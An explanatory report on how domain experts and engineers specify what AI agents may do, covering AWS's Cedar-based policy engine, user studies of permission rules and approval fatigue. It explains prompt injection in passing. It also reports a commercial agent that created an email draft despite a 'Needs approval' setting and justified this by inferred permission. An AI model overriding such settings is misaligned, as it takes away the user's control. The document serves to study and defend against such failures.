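# Letting domain experts, not just engineers, specify what AI agents may do

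## What does it mean to specify what an AI agent may do?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. A chatbot that only writes replies can give a customer wrong information, but an agent connected to a shop's payment system can also send that customer money. Each request to a tool is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and some arguments. For example, refund(order 17, $150) is a request for a $150 refund on order 17. An organisation that deploys an agent has to decide which tool calls the agent may make freely, which need someone's approval first, and which it may never make.

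The people who know what an AI agent should be allowed to do often do not write software. At a retailer whose agent handles customer-support messages, the compliance officer might say that the agent may refund up to $200, that a larger refund needs a manager's approval, and that an account under fraud review gets no refund. The officer is a domain expert, a person who knows the rules of the work, such as compliance, operations, finance or medicine, but is not a software engineer. The officer's intent is what the officer wants the agent to be allowed and forbidden to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. Specifying what the agent may do means turning this intent into a form that a computer can apply to every tool call.

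A rule is a single statement that allows or forbids some class of tool calls. A policy is the set of rules that together determine which calls the agent may make.

### A gateway between the agent and its tools

A language model cannot move money on its own. It produces text, and ordinary software reads that text and runs whichever tool the model named. An organisation can check each tool call before it runs. The software that does this, called a policy engine, sits outside the model, compares the call with the policy, and allows or blocks it.

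Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a policy engine as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The engine is attached to a gateway, the single point through which the agent calls its tools. The engine's rules can be written in Cedar, an open-source permissions language that AWS developed. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, authors now use Dogwood, a newer language that accepts every valid Cedar policy and adds conditions about what happened earlier in a session.

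AWS's *Policy Overview* sets out what happens to a tool call on its way through, and the retailer's refund(order 17, $150) would take the same route. The gateway receives the call together with a signed token that identifies the caller. From these it builds a request with four parts:

- the principal, meaning who is asking, which comes from the token;
- the action, which is the name of the tool;
- the resource, which is the gateway itself;
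- the context, which holds the tool's arguments, in this case order 17 and $150.

The engine tests the rules against this request and returns a decision, and the refund tool runs only if the decision is to allow.

Rules can disagree, so the engine needs a procedure for deciding which one takes precedence, called a conflict-resolution method. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes one with three steps. If any rule that forbids the request matches, the engine denies it. If only rules that permit the request match, the engine allows it. If no rule matches, the engine denies the request. This last step, known as default deny, means the agent may do only what somebody has expressly permitted, so an engine with no rules blocks everything. Other systems use different methods, and the choice affects how accurately people write policies.

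### Instructions and enforced rules

Somebody at the retailer could instead type "never refund more than $200 without a manager's approval" into the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads before each conversation. This is simpler because it requires no new language or gateway, and the model would probably comply most of the time.

However, a rule in the system prompt works only if the model follows it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that a security design should treat the model as untrusted. Models do not reliably separate commands from data, since both arrive as text, so a model may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a customer's message or a tool's output. This is called prompt injection. A model can also make mistakes without any attacker. Either problem can lead the agent to break a rule in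 its system prompt. If the rule is in the gateway instead, the agent can still request a $450 refund, but the gateway blocks the request. The gateway can also remove from the agent's list of tools any tool that the policy would always deny.

External rules are also limited, because the policy engine has little information beyond the request itself. It cannot tell whether the parcel really arrived broken. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a command to delete all temporary files in a project. Whether that is safe depends on the project and on how its owner works, which no list of forbidden commands captures. Written instructions are therefore still useful alongside a policy engine. They can guide the agent's judgement about which customers deserve $150, while the engine limits the damage if that judgement is bad.

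A domain expert such as a compliance officer can write a system prompt right away, but an enforced rule has to be expressed in a formal language.

### The refund policy in Cedar

Here are the officer's three statements as three Cedar rules, with the gateway's long identifier shortened. Two slashes mark a comment, which the engine ignores.

```
// Rule 1: refunds up to $200
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___refund",
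  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount <= 200 };

// Rule 2: any refund that a manager has approved
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway"
)
when { context.input.managerApproved };

// Rule 3: no refund for accounts under fraud review
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___refund",
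  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway"
)
when { context.input.underFraudReview };
```

The first word of each rule is its effect, `permit` or `forbid`. The three lines in parentheses are its scope. `principal` on its own places no restriction on who is asking. The `action` line limits the rule to the refund tool, and the `resource` line limits it to the retailer's gateway. The condition follows `when`. `context.input.amount` is the amount in the current tool call, so Rule 1 matches any refund of $200 or less. Rule 2 matches a refund of any size if the field `managerApproved` is true. Rule 3 matches every refund to an account under review, and because `forbid` takes precedence over `permit`, it overrides the other two.

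Five requests show how the rules combine.

| Refund | Manager approved | Under fraud review | Matching rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | no | no | 1 | Allow |
| $450 | no | no | none | Deny |
| $450 | yes | no | 2 | Allow |
| $150 | no | yes | 1 and 3 | Deny |
| $450 | yes | yes | 2 and 3 | Deny |

The last column lists effective permissions, which are what the policy allows after the engine combines all the rules. A person who reads only Rule 1 would expect the fourth request to succeed.

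A policy can allow tool calls that its author meant to forbid, or forbid calls that its author meant to allow. Let W be the set of calls the author wants allowed, and A the set the policy allows. A call in A but not in W is an over-permissive error, and a call in W but not in A is an over-restrictive error. If the retailer forgot Rule 3, every refund to a suspect account would be an over-permissive error. If someone typed `<` instead of `<=` in Rule 1, a refund of exactly $200 would need a manager, which is an over-restrictive error.

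That second slip appears in the example AWS uses to introduce Cedar policies. The stated requirement is that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but the code beneath it tests for `amount < 500`, so the policy denies a $500 refund that the requirement allows.

### From intent to enforcement

Four conversions turn the officer's intent into a blocked refund, and something can be lost in each. The intent is converted into words, the words into rules, the rules into a combined effect, and that effect into enforcement.

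Putting the officer's intent into words requires choosing whether "up to $200" means $200 per refund, per order, or per customer per month. The officer may never have had to choose before, because a human support worker would have understood that paying $450 as three refunds of $150 is cheating. Rule 1 applies the limit to each refund, so it would allow all three. Plain Cedar could not do much better, because it evaluates each request without regard to earlier ones, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains. Dogwood can keep a running total, but AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* notes that the total covers a single session and that a caller can reset it by opening a new one. A monthly limit per customer would therefore need another source of information.

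A rule can refer only to the actors, actions, resources and attributes listed in the policy engine's schema. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that AgentCore generates this schema automatically from the descriptions of the gateway's tools, making each tool an action and each of its arguments a field. The retailer's refund tool takes only an order number and an amount, so two of the three rules can't be written until an engineer adds the fields they depend on, `managerApproved` and `underFraudReview`.

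The engineer needs to add them in a way that doesn't let the model supply their values. If the engineer takes the obvious route and makes them two more arguments of the refund tool, the model will fill them in. Rule 2 would then accept the agent's word that a manager had approved, and a customer who talked the agent into claiming so would get the money. AWS's account of why it chose Cedar explains that tool inputs originate with the model, whereas the model cannot alter a value that comes from the caller's identity token. A sounder design uses Dogwood's event history. AWS gives an example in which an agent may transfer money only to an account that a lookup tool returned within the last hour. Similarly, the retailer could build an approval tool and permit a large refund only if that tool had recently returned an approval for the same order and amount, provided that only a manager can make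 it return one. The fraud flag needs similar care and should come from the fraud team's records. The officer's three sentences don't indicate how either fact should be established.

AgentCore can also produce a rule from an English sentence. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* uses the example "Only allow refunds under 1000 dollars". However accurate its translations are, the translator uses the same schema as a human author, so it cannot refer to an approval that the schema lacks.

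A rule's effect depends on the other rules it is combined with. Suppose the author had written the second statement the way people tend to say it, as "forbid refunds over $200 unless a manager approves." In Cedar, an `unless` clause on a `forbid` rule only states when that rule stops applying. It doesn't grant permission, so a manager's approval alone would not allow the refund, even though the wording suggests it would. With Rule 1 as the only `permit`, an approved refund of $450 would match no rule, and default deny would block it.

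Two rules that are each sensible can also conflict, leaving one with no effect. In one AWS example, the first rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, but the second forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, so the first never applies. AgentCore runs an automated check that can catch such conflicts before the rules take effect, but it can't determine which rule the author would rather keep.

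A correct policy has no effect if the system around it fails to apply it. AgentCore's engine has a testing mode, LOG_ONLY, that records decisions without enforcing them. The engine also checks only calls that pass through the gateway, so it does not constrain calls an agent makes to the payment system by another route. According to Cedar's security documentation, the engine ignores any rule that produces an error during evaluation. Ignoring a `permit` rule can only block more calls, but ignoring a `forbid` rule can let through calls it was meant to block. AgentCore reduces this risk by checking rules against the schema when the author submits them, which catches references to fields that do not exist.

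Restrictions can also be lost as a policy moves between systems. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues the agent a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service would accept this credential as valid and deliver mail to anyone. Zhou and Zhang require that every effect the implementation allows also be one that the approved policy allows. A system can meet that requirement while enforcing the wrong policy, so they treat capturing what the user permits and enforcing it as separate obligations.

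### Who writes policies today

Most research and engineering effort has gone into the second obligation, and the person expected to write the policy is usually technical. Wang and colleagues' survey, which runs to April 2026, covers 59 research papers, 21 agent systems in production use and 26 plugins that add security. Thirteen of the papers and 14 of the production systems include a way to write a policy. In nine of the 13 papers and most of the production systems, developers and administrators are expected to write it. In four papers, a language model drafts the policy for a person to review, but none of the production systems did this.

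End users are not the expected policy authors in any of the 13 papers, but in practice they write four of the policy layers that Wang and colleagues catalogued (one product can have several layers). An example is CLAUDE.md, a file of plain-English instructions for the coding agent Claude Code. Such a file is enforced only by the model's compliance, which the survey calls "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

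The survey finds that who writes the rules, what form the rules take and how strongly they are enforced are linked. End users write rules in English and rely on the model to follow them, while developers write configuration files or code that a separate engine enforces. Wang and colleagues call this gap a "usability cliff" because a user would have to become a developer to get the stronger enforcement. Two of the four end-user layers they surveyed are partial exceptions. Claude Code's list of blocked commands and the session settings of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent do run on a separate engine, but they are only lists and switches, which could not express the retailer's refund policy, with its threshold, approval and exception.

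The survey's categories of author are developers, end users, administrators, security experts and language models. It does not mention the compliance officer, who differs from the survey's end users because they set limits on an agent that works for them. The officer sets limits on an agent that deals with thousands of strangers, and is accountable for the result.

Research on enforcement has a similar gap. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that every access-control and enforcement mechanism in them assumes a trustworthy author has specified the policy correctly. The papers examine whether the system enforces that policy. None studies a policy that is mistakenly too broad, contradicts itself, or grants more than its author intended because a narrower grant was more work and time was short. Rashidi thinks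 it plausible that such mistakes cause at least as much real-world risk as enforcement failures, but this is a conjecture because this literature does not measure them. The review focuses on coding agents, though it includes papers on browser agents and multi-agent systems. Its main concern is the boundary between an agent and the machine it runs on, not business rules like the retailer's.

### Domain experts as authors

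AWS presents its product as a way for more people to write the rules for agents. In *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025), AWS pitched writing rules in plain English to development, compliance and security teams. Three months later, in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), it said security, compliance and operations teams could define rules "without modifying agent code". The technical documentation, however, is written for developers. Its introductory tutorial starts with an AWS account, a programming environment and a command-line tool, so a compliance officer following it would need help by the second step.

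Still, there is a good case for having the officer write the rule, partly because only the officer knows whether a manager's approval should override a fraud review, or why the threshold is $200. An engineer who writes the rule from the officer's email has to guess at whatever the email leaves out, and the officer never reads the code that contains the guess. Wang and colleagues make a related argument that when people state their limits on an agent directly, a language model doesn't have to infer them, which avoids the errors and manipulation that inference allows. An engineer working from an email has to infer those limits too.

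The other part is responsibility. If the agent pays out on a fraudulent account, the compliance officer will have to explain it to an auditor, which is hard if the officer can neither write nor read the policy. Rules kept in one place outside the agent's code are at least easier to inspect than checks scattered across many tools. AWS also claims that auditors without a technical background can understand Cedar. Its evidence is a rule granting bulk discounts to platinum customers, printed next to an English translation. This shows only that a reader who has the translation can follow the code, and AWS reports no trial with auditors.

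The officer faces two difficulties. Rules interact, so someone can read each one correctly and still not understand the policy. In an example from AWS, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of 50 items or more, unless the order includes limited-edition products. An editor adds a second condition to the exception, so that it now applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new rule allows more than the old one, although it is longer and looks stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked, now gets the discount.

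The second difficulty is that the worst mistakes are hard to notice. When a policy wrongly denies a refund, the customer complains, but a refund it wrongly allows looks like any other, so the error may remain for months until somebody exploits it or an auditor happens to find it. InfoQ reports an example from AWS's release of Dogwood in which the outcome depends on one word. A policy caps total transfers at $5,000, and three transfers of $2,000 arrive at the same moment. If the policy adds up requests, it denies the third. If it adds up responses, which the system records only once a transfer has gone through, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so the policy allows all three. Both versions read sensibly, and both would pass a test that sent the transfers one after another.

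An engineer could easily make that last mistake too, and AWS published the warning for engineers. So these difficulties are an argument against careless authorship in general, and against domain experts in particular only if experts make such mistakes more often or are worse at finding them. Each group can also notice errors that the other would probably miss. The officer is unlikely to spot that the model fills in `managerApproved`, and the engineer is unlikely to know a fourth rule that nobody mentioned, which is that the retailer's managers may not approve refunds to their own relatives.

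## What happens when people without software training set an agent's permissions?

Few researchers have asked people from outside the software industry to set limits on an agent and then checked what the agent did. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of supervising an agent, one of which let people write their own rules in advance. People who wrote rules stopped fewer unrequested actions than people who wrote none.

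### One simulated day under three designs

Yan recruited US residents through the user-research platform UserTesting in August 2026, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and analysed results from 113 people. Each of them supervised a scripted assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and some tidying up in the evening. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary to do what the person had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport or sending an RSVP to a dinner host. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task. The assistant proposed to call the airport to confirm the flight, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, announce the trip in a public post, read recent bank transactions and read private messages. The screen described each action in plain words but did not mark which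 ones were overreach.

The three designs differed in who decided, and when:

- **Approve every action.** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions as they came up.
- **Automated review.** For 44 people, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run and referred ten to the person, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Standing rules.** 35 people first set four rules that would apply to every later action of a kind. The kinds were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each, the person chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". Five routine actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell under none of the four and ran without a prompt.

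The automated reviewer could allow an action or refer it to the person, but could not block it. So under the first two designs a person decided on every overreach action, and only a standing rule could settle one in advance.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
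| Time spent per person, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Yan estimated that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), after adjusting for the particular actions and their order. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the first difference remained statistically significant, but the second narrowly did not.

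A design can block a lot of overreach by blocking everything, so Yan also counted how many of the necessary actions went through. The share was 94.1% for people who approved every action and 96.9% for people with automated review. Completion was also high with standing rules. Among the people Yan assigned at random, it was 3.8 points higher than with approving every action (0.0 to 7.6) and 0.7 points higher than with automated review (1.9 lower to 3.4 higher). The weaker protection of standing rules may therefore have come with slightly more useful work.

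Standing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% compared with approving every action. They saved an estimated 12.9 seconds, but this is uncertain, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. Yan expects the saving to grow over longer use, since people set the rules once, while prompts to approve each action keep coming. Participants reported feeling about equally in control under all three designs, even though the designs did not protect them equally.

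### Most of the rules postponed the decision

The 35 people in the standing-rules group set 140 rules, and 114 of those were "ask". Only 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four kinds of action. Each person faced seven overreach actions, which makes 245 in total, and this is what the rules did with them:

| Rule covering the action | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
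|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, 133 had a person's explicit approval. All but two of the 35 people approved at least one.

An "ask" rule postpones the decision on a tool call until somebody answers. It seems like a cautious middle setting, but nobody can tell from the rules alone whether the policy will turn out over-permissive. That depends on the answers, which people give one at a time, usually while they are trying to get something else done.

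People had a good reason to postpone some of these decisions. Before the simulated day, each participant answered two example questions for each kind of action, one about something they had requested and one about something they had not. (For private information, both examples were unrequested.) In 66 of the 140 cases, the person gave two different answers, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules. An "ask" rule makes sense when a single rule has to cover both examples. "Never spend money" would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the ride the person needed to get to the airport. "Never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions.

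However, mixed feelings don't explain everything. In 22 cases the person had answered "automatically" to both examples or "never" to both, but people chose the matching rule in only 11 of these and "ask" in 10. Private information is the clearest case because both private-data actions in the simulation were overreach, so a "never" rule wouldn't have blocked anything the assistant should have done. Ten people chose "never", but 23 chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 requests they received. Including the two people who chose "allow", the assistant read private data in 36 of 70 attempts. The participants couldn't have known that both actions would be overreach, and Yan thinks keeping their options open may have seemed reasonable to them.

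Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. Another possible explanation is that the rules were too coarse. Participants could not set a spending limit or name a trusted recipient, so no one could have used this interface to write the retailer's rule of refunds up to $200. Yan's results fit both explanations, and people might postpone fewer decisions if they could add conditions.

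### Were the approvals mistakes?

Yan defined overreach by comparing each action with the assigned task, not by whether the person wanted it. Someone who accepts $12 travel insurance, for example, may simply want it. People viewed the seven actions differently, as the approval rates show. Each rate is the percentage of people prompted about an action who approved it.

| Overreach action | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
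|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Nearly everybody agreed to the airport call, so approving it probably reflected a real preference rather than a lapse of judgement. Real preferences can explain why people approved some overreach, but not why the standing-rules group approved more of it, since all three groups considered the same actions. Without the airport call, the overall approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the gap does not depend on that one action.

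Some of the gap arises because people who had set "never" for a kind of action received no prompts about it. The prompts therefore went disproportionately to people with a more relaxed view, which raises the approval rates in the last column. This can't explain the whole gap, because when automatic outcomes are included, 60% of overreach actions ran under standing rules, compared with 40% when people had to approve each action.

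Tiredness is also a poor explanation, because the people who answered the most prompts approved the smallest share. Perhaps setting some rules made people feel they had already dealt with the dangerous decisions. This is a guess, and Yan did not ask participants for their reasons.

Yan also measured, without relying on the study's definition of overreach, how often the outcome of an action agreed with what the same person had said beforehand about such actions. Agreement was 75.2% when people were asked to approve every action and 74.1% with automated review. With standing rules, it was 3.3 points lower than with automated review (10.8 lower to 4.2 higher), so writing rules did not bring the agent's behaviour closer to what people had said they wanted. In 56 cases, someone who had earlier answered "never" later got a prompt about a matching overreach action, and in 24 of them the person approved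 it. Some of those people may have changed their minds when they saw that the purchase was only $12.

Yan's group assignment is another possible weakness. Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited more only for the standing-rules group, where these later recruits make up 19 of the 35 members. The later recruits did not cause the gap, which was larger among the 94 people from the random phase, at 25.0 points compared with approving every action (9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points compared with automated review (4.4 to 33.5). But only 16 of those 94 were in the standing-rules group, and random assignment in equal proportions to three groups would rarely produce so few. If people abandoned that version more often than the others, those who finished it may not be typical.

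It is hard to say how much of this applies to a company. Yan's participants were supervising a personal assistant that spent imaginary money, and they were entitled to change their minds about what they wanted, for example by approving a lounge pass. A support worker who allows a $450 refund without authority has broken a rule, even if the customer deserves the money. In the retailer's policy, the compliance officer writes the rule and a manager answers the prompt. The rule that lets a manager approve any refund is effectively an "ask" rule, so its effect depends on how carefully the manager reads each request. Managers might be stricter than Yan's participants because they are accountable for their approvals, or less strict because they have queues of customers waiting.

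### Postponed decisions in other studies

Participants in an earlier experiment were similarly reluctant to set permissions in advance. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 US adults which personal data an assistant could share with which tools, such as passport details with a travel-booking service. Participants could answer "always share", "never share", or a one-time yes or no with "ask me next time". On average, they chose "always share" for 33.8% of items and "never share" for 10.7%. For the rest, more than half of the items, they wanted the assistant to ask again.

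Wu and colleagues also scored the answers against their own list of the data each tool needed. Sharing anything not on the list counted as an error, as did withholding anything on it. No participant got every item right, and only 18.7% got at least 90% right. Sharing too much was the more common error, especially with data that seemed harmless. Participants shared the name of a workspace unnecessarily in 88.9% of cases. They made the opposite error with sensitive data, and in about 46% of cases withheld a Social Security number that the tool needed. The researchers again decided what counted as an error, and a person who withholds a Social Security number may be making an informed choice.

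Many of the errors began with a misunderstanding of the task. When the assistant requested data it did not need, participants shared it about 78% of the time if they believed it was necessary, and withheld it 62.5% of the time if they recognised that it was not. This is a reason to expect domain experts to do better, since they know what the work requires, but even participants who recognised that the data was unnecessary often shared it.

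Setting permissions is difficult even for people who can program. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skim them, a fifth said they approve by default, and a third admitted they had become less careful over time. Yet 22.4% said they refuse to give blanket permission and prefer the agent to ask each time. One interviewee who read every request called it "exhausting". These answers are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher.

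*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity have told the US government that approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them, is a core vulnerability.

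If people won't set rules in advance and later stop reading prompts, software could try to learn the rules from their answers. Yan suggests that an assistant could notice when somebody keeps approving messages to the same recipient, and propose a narrow rule for the person to confirm. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicts a person's next answer from their earlier answers and those of similar people, with 85.1% accuracy. But that figure measures how often the model matched participants' choices, and participants often overshared. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Yan's approach is safer because the person has to confirm the rule, but a tired person can also confirm it without reading it.

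### Translating plain categories into tools

Yan's participants saw a tool's technical name only if they opened a pop-up. They set rules about consequences, such as spending or deleting, which is an attractive approach for domain experts too. A compliance officer knows what it means for an agent to send customer data outside the company, but is unlikely to know which of 200 tools can do it. A person or a program has to work out which tools fall under each category. Yan did this by hand for the simulated day, so sorting errors could not affect the results. In a separate test, Yan measured how well a language model could do it.

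Yan collected 538 tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of offering tools to agents. Yan selected 120 of them, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones, for three people to label independently. They labelled what each tool can do (read, delete, send, spend and so on), whether it handles sensitive data, and whether it affects anyone or anything beyond the user's own environment. Their labels agreed closely. Then a mapper built on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the same tools from their names, descriptions and lists of arguments. Yan used 20 of the 120 tools to improve the mapper's instructions and the other 100 to test it.

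The mapper identified the main action correctly for 90.0% of those 100 tools. A tool can perform several actions, and the mapper found exactly the right set for only 69.0%. It was right about sensitive data for 77.8% and outside effects for 86.9%. Simpler methods did worse. For example, matching keywords such as "delete" in a tool's name or description found the exact set for 43.3% of all 120 tools, compared with 72.5% for the language model.

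Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The mapper failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4% of the tools it should have left alone. The rule's author has no way to see the misses, because the rule itself is correct. When Yan sent low-confidence labels to a person for review, the misses fell to 11% and the unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. Review helped only a little because the mapper was usually confident even when it was wrong, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

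The labels could also change between runs. Yan picked ten difficult tools and ten clear ones and ran the mapper ten times on each. The clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the difficult ones got action labels that varied. A company could avoid this by storing one set of labels and having an engineer check it, which would also catch some of the misses.

The mapper also labels tools rather than individual calls. It would mark the retailer's refund tool as one that spends money, but could not distinguish a $150 refund from a $450 one. To treat those refunds differently, the policy needs a condition on the amount, like those in Cedar. Yan did not test tools with intentionally misleading descriptions, and concludes that the mapper is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

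### Why authors' approval of their own policies is weak evidence

Another approach is to let people express what they want loosely and have software help make it precise. *Sketch-Based Access Control* (Monteiro and Das, 2026) describes a tool in which people draw their policy. A user might sketch a camera, a housemate and an arrow between them, and label the arrow "only when I'm away". A language model turns the drawing into structured rules stating who may do what, to which device, and when. It then identifies risks, gaps and conflicts. Finally, the tool shows short scenarios near the edges of the policy, such as a guest trying to view the front camera at 11 pm, and the outcome the policy would produce in each. The user can then revise the rules.

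Fourteen people tried it for about an hour each, using situations from their own homes and workplaces. Eleven drew people, actions or conditions that they had left out of the preferences they wrote beforehand. The scenarios prompted further changes. One participant who had given access to "friends" narrowed this to a list of approved friends after reading about a friend of a friend. Another, who had limited guests' Wi-Fi to certain hours, added an exception after reading about a guest who arrived one minute early. When participants wrote out their preferences again from memory afterwards, they included many of the refinements. This is good evidence that the process helps people work out what they want.

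Participants also rated how well the final policies matched their intent. The average was 4.71 out of 5 overall and 4.85 for individual policies, and ten of the 14 participants gave every policy full marks. These ratings measure satisfaction with the text of the rules, not accuracy. The tool has no policy engine, so no rule was ever applied to a real request. Participants had just finished revising the rules with help from a model that wrote both the rules and the scenarios for checking them. If the model misunderstood something and no scenario exposed it, the participant would have had no reason to lower the score. Participants' intent also changed during the session, partly in response to the model's suggestions, which makes a close match at the end less surprising.

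The study didn't compare the tool with any other, and each participant's situation involved at most two devices and two groups of people, so few rules could interact. Yan's results are another reason for caution, because participants felt as much in control with the least protective design as with the others. A stronger test would have the policy's author decide a new set of requests one by one, then run the same requests through the policy and count the disagreements. This would show both where the policy allows too much and where it allows too little.

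Monteiro and Das do not claim to have shown correctness in that sense, and they name a connection to a real engine as an important next step. The difficulty is general, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes it as an unresolved tension between making a policy plain enough for non-experts to check and precise enough for software to enforce. The review says one possible solution is to have the user approve or narrow a readable draft, but notes that no version of this yet comes with guarantees.

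### What commercial agents let people set

Products already in use offer much less than these prototypes. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, then tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Twelve of the proposals address keeping user effort low, eleven address stating the policy in a formally precise way, and twelve address enforcing it without relying on a language model's judgement, but none fully achieves all three aims. Only six clearly let a user change or withdraw a permission after granting it.

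The commercial agents tended either to ask the user constantly or to give the user little or no say. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, for example, required approval for every action that was subject to a permission, and users could not grant approval in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions, and the agent freely opened Gmail, which it needed permission to do elsewhere.

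Michael and Roesner's most worrying finding concerns the setting that Yan's participants liked best. Anthropic's Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that it had marked the request as not requiring approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The only way they found to prevent this was to block the tool. A draft email is harmless, but people who choose "Needs approval" rely on being asked. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they could not withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it, and old sessions kept the access when reopened. Companies revise these products often, so the details may have changed.

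Settings like these would not suit the retailer anyway. Michael and Roesner point out that a customer-service agent must not let any single user decide what it may do.

### Professionals as authors

No research preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a study in which compliance or operations staff wrote permissions for an agent's tools. Some studies come close, such as *Towards Human-Centered RegTech* (2025), which interviewed 24 professionals about the compliance risks of using language models at work. They worried about leaking data and improvised precautions, such as distorting what they typed, but they were describing their own use of the models and did not write rules for an agent.

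In the closest study, experts wrote rules for what a chatbot should say. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyPad*, brought together 22 professionals, ten from mental health and twelve from law, in eight small groups. Each group drafted rules in a shared editor and immediately saw how a model behaved when it followed them. Some of the rules resemble a compliance officer's rules about when to involve a person. For example, one group of legal experts wrote that the model should always refer the user to a lawyer if the conversation contains privileged information. But the rules were instructions to a model, and no policy engine enforced them.

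Feng and colleagues measured whether the experts contributed anything new. Of the statements written with their full tool, 51.9% contained ideas missing from a set of existing rules that included OpenAI's and Anthropic's published ones, compared with 18.2% of those written with a simpler editor. This supports the argument that domain experts know things developers leave out, but it doesn't measure whether a rule has the effect its author intended. When experts from other groups rated the finished policies, they agreed about equally with those written with either tool.

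When the experts edited one of the model's replies, the full tool could also propose a general rule based on the edit. They accepted every rule it proposed, and one participant said that even the suggestions that weren't "dead on" had given the group ideas. Accepting an imprecise rule does little harm in a brainstorming session, where people can revise the draft later, but in a policy engine an accepted rule takes effect as written.

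## How often do the people now responsible for permissions get them wrong?

If the retailer does not let its compliance officer write the refund policy, an engineer or system administrator will. Whether that is safer depends on how often engineers and administrators make mistakes. They have been writing permissions for firewalls, file servers, office doors and cloud services for decades, and researchers have examined some of those permissions.

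### Corporate firewalls

A firewall controls which traffic may pass between two networks, much as a policy engine controls what an agent may do with its tools. An administrator writes the firewall's rules. Companies rarely show these rules to outsiders because doing so would help an attacker, but Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University saw some through his work on commercial firewall-auditing software.

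*A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) examined the rules of 37 firewalls from 2000 and 2001. Wool didn't know what each organisation wanted its firewall to allow, so he looked for 12 settings that break well-established security guidelines. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Almost 80% of the firewalls had a rule that let any type of service in from outside, which Wool calls a gross mistake. One firewall had a single error, and all the others had more.

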